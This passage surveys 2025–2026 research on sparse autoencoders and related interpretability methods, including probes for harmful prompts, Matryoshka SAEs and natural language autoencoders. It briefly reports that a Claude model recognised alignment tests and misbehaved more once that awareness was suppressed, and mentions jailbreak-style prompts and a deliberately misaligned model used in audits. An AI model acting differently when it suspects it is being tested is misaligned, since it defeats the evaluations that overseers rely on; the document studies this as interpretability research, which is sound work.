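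ITDA has no random starting weights, so running it twice on the same text in the same order gives the same dictionary. That removes the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs, but it doesn't make the dictionary unique in the sense of the ICLR paper. The researcher still chooses the threshold, and a lower one gives a larger dictionary. The number of steps also affects what ITDA stores. In the worked example, one step leaves an error of 0.16, so ITDA would store (1, 2) even at a threshold of 0.1.

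The order of the training text also affects the dictionary. If the word "surprising" produces nearly the same activation in two passages, ITDA may store the activation from the first passage and rebuild the second from it. If the passages were reversed, it would store the other activation, with a different label. Leask and colleagues think the order could be very important and want others to investigate it.

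There is also little reason to expect the entries to be atomic. An activation reflects everything the model represents at one token, which may include the word, its grammatical role and the topic of the passage. To use the ICLR paper's example, ITDA stores "blue square" when it can't rebuild a blue square well, and it has no mechanism for separating the colour from the shape.

The same difficulty makes the labels less useful than they seem, because a label gives a token and its context but doesn't show which of them matters. The homework entry, for example, comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help. A reader who saw only the highlighted token would think the entry stood for "a", but the inputs that activate it most strongly are mostly about helping students.

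Full decompositions are even harder to read. The ITDA paper gives one for a token in a medical abstract about repairing kidney artery aneurysms, using up to 40 entries. The largest contribution comes from a report on two dental implant cases, which makes sense for a medical text. But the list also includes a programmer's question about a Python function and a passage about a LEGO set, both with smaller coefficients. Such entries may correct for parts of earlier entries that didn't fit, in which case their labels are little help in understanding the medical text.

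Leask and colleagues recommend ITDA where training SAEs would take too much compute, as with very large models, or where a project needs many dictionaries. They do not propose it as a general replacement for SAEs. For tracing how a model carries out a task, they would still use an SAE if a public one exists.

### Larger SAEs and cheaper transfer

The case for ITDA on very large models has weakened since 2025, at least for well-funded researchers. The interpretability company Goodfire has trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. A machine with eight graphics processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could finish in about six hours. The post doesn't mention a public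 release, so it doesn't by itself overturn the statement about open SAEs. But SAE training is no longer limited to models with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

ITDA would still need far less data. At Goodfire's speed, a single machine could collect 1.2 million activations in about a minute and a half, although nobody has shown that so few would be enough for a model of this size. For smaller models, ITDA's advantage may be smaller than the ITDA paper suggests, because Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful SAE.

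Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) reduced both of the problems that motivated ITDA while keeping SAEs. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, they learned an affine map (a linear transformation plus a fixed offset) from one language model's activations to another's and used it to transfer an SAE's weights, which makes it possible to compare the two models' representations. A transferred SAE can also serve as the starting point for training one on a larger model, which cut the compute for some training runs by 50%. This saving is much smaller than ITDA's, but the result is an ordinary SAE, without ITDA's loss of reconstruction quality.

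### Related methods: probes and matching pursuit SAEs

Leask has also used stored activations to describe the directions that linear probes learn. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. The probe learns a direction in activation space that can be as hard to interpret as an unlabelled SAE latent, and it may rely on a misleading correlation in the examples.

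In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations while maintaining its performance. The probe is then a short list of passages and weights, which a researcher can in principle use to rebuild it in a fine-tuned version of the model by running the same passages through that version. Leask and Al Moubayed report that these probes are unaffected by affine transformations of the activations. Ordinary probes often work poorly after fine-tuning. They find that this is sometimes partly because fine-tuning has transformed the activations in a simple way, so the model's representations have changed less than other methods indicate. This approach avoids the problem of canonical units because the researcher chooses the property in advance and needs to describe only one direction, not build a complete dictionary.

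In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which keeps matching pursuit but goes back to a learned dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes it as working like a TopK SAE that selects its latents one after another instead of all at once.

The order of selection matters when decoder directions overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes an ordinary SAE's encoder as a one-pass approximation to finding the best sparse combination. In the earlier example, an encoder that scored both entries against (1, 2) in one pass, using the entries themselves as its weights, would give them strengths of 1 and 2.2. Because this counts the entries' overlap twice, the reconstruction would be (2.32, 1.76), with a squared error of 1.8, compared with 0.0576 for matching pursuit after two steps. A trained encoder has its own weights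 and can correct some of this, but Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass SAEs still work best when their directions are nearly at right angles. That could be a handicap if a model's features are related, as "weekday" and "Monday" presumably are.

Costa and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. With 1,000 latents, the MP-SAE rebuilt the images better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity level they tried. It tended to start with a latent that looked like a whole digit and then refine it with individual pen strokes. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions than the others, but the latents it chose for any one image overlapped less.

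The advantage has only partly carried over to language models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, MP-SAEs reconstruct activations better than one-pass SAEs but take much longer to train. They also do worse on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known property. On the same model, ITDA trained quickly but reconstructed activations poorly. Both methods use matching pursuit and differ mainly in where their dictionaries come from, so ITDA's speed and its weakness on Gemma probably both come from using stored activations as the dictionary.

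## 2025 and 2026: the debate over whether sparse autoencoders are useful

Leask's experiments mainly test whether SAE latents are the true units of a model's representations, which is a separate question from whether SAEs help researchers with practical tasks. A latent for Einstein can be split into parts and still help someone work out why a model gave a strange answer. And even a perfect list of a model's features might identify dangerous requests no better than a simple classifier does.

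Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 it published a negative result on their usefulness and announced it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) described using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. They compared linear probes, which use the whole activation, with probes that use only one SAE latent or a few. They thought the SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar prompts, though they didn't expect this on prompts similar to the training examples. If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few latents should pick up the relevant concept and ignore accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

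The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Both sets included disguised prompts. Some harmful requests came with text meant to get around the model's safety training, and some harmless requests quoted alarming text but asked only for a simple operation on it. The test set included kinds of disguise that the training set didn't.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent scored lower, even after the team had trained the SAEs further on chat conversations to make the comparison fairer. Probes with five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe, but their scores fell more from familiar to unfamiliar prompts than the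 linear probe's did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance dropped by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE's reconstruction error can therefore matter more on unfamiliar data.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to represent question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. That also helped the linear probes, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports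 that simple methods without SAEs can also find such differences.

It isn't clear why the SAE probes did worse. The model may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the SAEs failed to learn. Or harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case a linear probe would have the advantage of using all of them, even if the SAE were working as intended. Only the first explanation would be evidence against the SAE's decomposition. Either way, the linear probe is the better choice for detecting harmful prompts.

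### The reasons for the decision

Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have made them change direction. They also cite other negative results on probing, on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations) and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE probes rarely outperformed ordinary ones across a wide variety of datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that research, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough baseline. The two projects aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

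The third reason was the known flaws of SAEs. In the discussion of the post, Nanda lists composition, missing features, low sensitivity (latents that fail to fire when they should) and absorption. Absorption happens when a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. For example, a latent for words starting with E might not fire on "Einstein" because Einstein has its own latent.

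The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and that the field had invested somewhat too much in them. It still expected them to be helpful in some situations, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour, and considered research on their limitations worthwhile. It recommended spending less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

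Much of this agrees with Leask's work. Smith and colleagues doubt that SAEs in their current form come close to a canonical set of concepts, and say it is unclear whether "true concepts" exist at all. Missing features and composition are the problems that stitching and meta-SAEs were designed to reveal. Smith and colleagues also call for ways to get similar results with less compute, and Leask presented ITDA, a method meant to do this, four months later. Nanda co-authored both the post and Leask's papers on SAEs and ITDA, so the shared concerns are unsurprising. But Leask was not an author of the post, and its main reasons are failures on practical tasks, which the ICLR paper did not try to establish. The overlap is therefore not evidence that Leask's results caused the decision.

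### Whether probing is a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to Nanda's description of the experiment as a test of whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In Marks's view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

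Nanda answered that the evidence as a whole had prompted the change of view. Nanda argued that if the case for SAEs rests on their practical value, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted SAE probes that performed nearly as well as linear probes, but took a clear gap as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

Marks has the better argument about what the experiment shows about the decomposition. Smith and colleagues themselves write that they had become less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But this doesn't answer the other half of Nanda's point, that SAEs are not a useful tool for the task.

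Marks also argued that losing to a linear probe should count against interpretability in general. Someone can use a probe as a classifier without understanding the direction it has learned, so its success suggests that the task didn't require interpretability. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the latents related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

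By the end of the discussion, the two sides disagreed less about what SAEs are. One participant compared them to clustering algorithms, which group data in useful ways without revealing its true categories. Marks agreed and said that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation probably had to revise their views substantially.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the composition problem

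Smith and colleagues single out Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging development. These are named after Russian nesting dolls because they contain smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first few latents have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. With $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ as the reconstruction from only the first *m* latents, and *M* as the set of group sizes, the loss is roughly:

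$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The blue square example shows why this discourages combined latents. Suppose the first six of 15 latents represent three colours and three shapes, and the other nine represent coloured shapes. The two groups are the first six latents and all 15, and S adds up the latents' strengths. If the SAE uses "blue" and "square", both reconstructions are perfect and the loss is 2λ. If it uses only "blue square", the full reconstruction is perfect, but the first six latents contribute nothing. That adds an error of 2 (the squared length of the activation), so the loss is 2 + 1.41λ. Using the separate latents therefore gives a lower loss when λ is below about 3.4. In an ordinary SAE, the combined latent gives a lower loss at any λ above zero.

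This protection depends on the group sizes. If the smallest group had room for nine latents, those latents could represent the nine coloured shapes, and the combined latents would again have the lower loss. To choose the sizes well, researchers would have to know roughly how many basic parts there are. Matryoshka training reduces one incentive for composition but adds another setting that affects which latents a researcher gets.

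Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on both absorption and composition. Google DeepMind later used the method for Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, and wrote in the release notice, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that it "resolves certain flaws" in the first collection. In the release's more cautious technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list as open questions whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting and whether SAEs combine independent features to improve sparsity. The method is therefore best regarded as reducing known flaws rather than producing atomic latents.

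### Readable latents in untrained models

Researchers often judge SAEs by how readable their latents are, but a result from the University of Bristol shows that this can mislead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good measure of whether an SAE has found learned features should give a low score to an SAE trained on such a model.

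As in the readability test for ITDA, a language model first described each latent. Here, it then judged whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control in which every token was replaced by fresh noise each time it appeared. For the smallest models, the trained version scored better.

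A random network still responds to the same word in similar ways, so an SAE can find readable latents for individual words. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones, as one would expect if trained models build up more abstract features.

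The 2026 revision of the paper therefore shows only that a high average readability score isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found something the model learned. It does not show that SAEs find the same latents in trained and random models, or that latents in trained models are meaningless. The same caution applies to the readability scores for ITDA and for latents that appear with only one random seed. In July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) still described SAEs as the standard way to decompose activations, and noted that researchers evaluate them mainly with correlational measures.

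### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December 2025, explains a broader change of direction by the Google DeepMind team. The team has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures progress on concrete tasks, and tries simple methods first.

SAEs are one of its main case studies. The team had spent months reducing the SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing how much a given improvement mattered in practice, and says it learned far more once it began testing them on tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

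The team's favourite example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it was good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from the difference between a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

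Google DeepMind cites an exception to this pattern, a study in which SAE-based classifiers detected personal information better than linear probes did, although they did worse on English-only data. Goodfire lists this work, with the Japanese company Rakuten, as a production deployment. So whether a linear probe is better depends on the data as well as the task.

The post also says that SAEs still have a significant reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away", and that larger SAEs keep finding concepts that were previously part of this error. This matches the evidence of incompleteness that Leask and colleagues found with stitching. A commenter objected that the team's focus on practical results could discourage fundamental discoveries, whose uses are hard to predict. The team accepts that some researchers should continue more ambitious work, but thinks too few take the practical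 approach.

Later that month, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. The team trained over a trillion parameters in total to produce the collection, which it released as a tool for others to use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that fundamental research on SAEs remains a low priority, consistent with the March decision.

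The collection lets users choose a dictionary size. For four layers of each model, it includes SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents and several levels of sparsity. The announcement suggests about 262,000 latents for studying behavioural traits, but often only 16,000 for tracing computations, where larger dictionaries require a lot of compute. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a size to suit the task. McDougall and colleagues also cite the stitching post that Leask co-wrote as evidence that smaller SAEs miss features that larger ones capture, and ask how much this matters in practice. Some of the SAEs come in versions trained with different random seeds, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on the training run.

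### Anthropic's continued use of SAEs, and an alternative

Anthropic has kept using SAEs to investigate its models. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, calls them "a valuable tool" for studying behaviours that matter for safety, such as signs of distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers typically start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for latents that were active. DeepMind also found SAEs helpful for this kind of open-ended search.

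Even a short conversation can produce thousands of active latents, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic therefore tried averaging the activations over a whole message and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, a chatbot wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the top latent of the SAE trained on averages was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

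Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two methods and chose the averaged latents as the better full description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the right message among ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words. The comparison also shows that the latents depend on the span of text a researcher chooses to decompose, as well as on dictionary size and seed.

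Anthropic has also developed a method that does not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They trained the two models together to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructions explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. They write that SAE latents can have "unpredictable coverage gaps" and can be difficult to interpret, whereas people can read these descriptions directly.

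During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

The researchers also gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. In earlier work with this model, searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to SAEs, but that requires access to the data. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data, which is stronger evidence that the tool is useful than a few well-chosen examples.

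However, the descriptions can include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The method also leaves open the question of canonical units, because many different descriptions could lead to nearly the same reconstruction.

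### Features that are curved

Research at Goodfire suggests another reason SAEs may not find a unique list of units. An SAE is built from straight directions, but a model may represent some concepts as curved shapes, called manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Goodfire's accompanying post, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, concludes that straight directions can capture curved geometry, but that each latent gives only a partial view of the shape.

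Suppose a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE that used one latent at a time could cover the circle with 12 evenly spaced directions, each standing for a two-hour period. The largest squared error would be about 0.067, for points 15 degrees from the nearest direction. With 24 latents, it would fall to about 0.017. Adding more latents would keep reducing the error, and each new one would have a clear meaning, but no number of latents would be the correct one. Alternatively, four latents pointing up, down, left and right could reconstruct every point exactly, using at most two at a time.

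In such a case, the natural unit is the circle, and both sets of latents describe it. This would explain some feature splitting without implying that the model has a growing number of separate features. It would also mean that a researcher looking for one latent per concept can miss structure that several latents represent together.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can detect. A larger dictionary or better agreement between seeds would therefore not be enough to show that an SAE had found every concept, because SAEs of the same design would miss the same ones.
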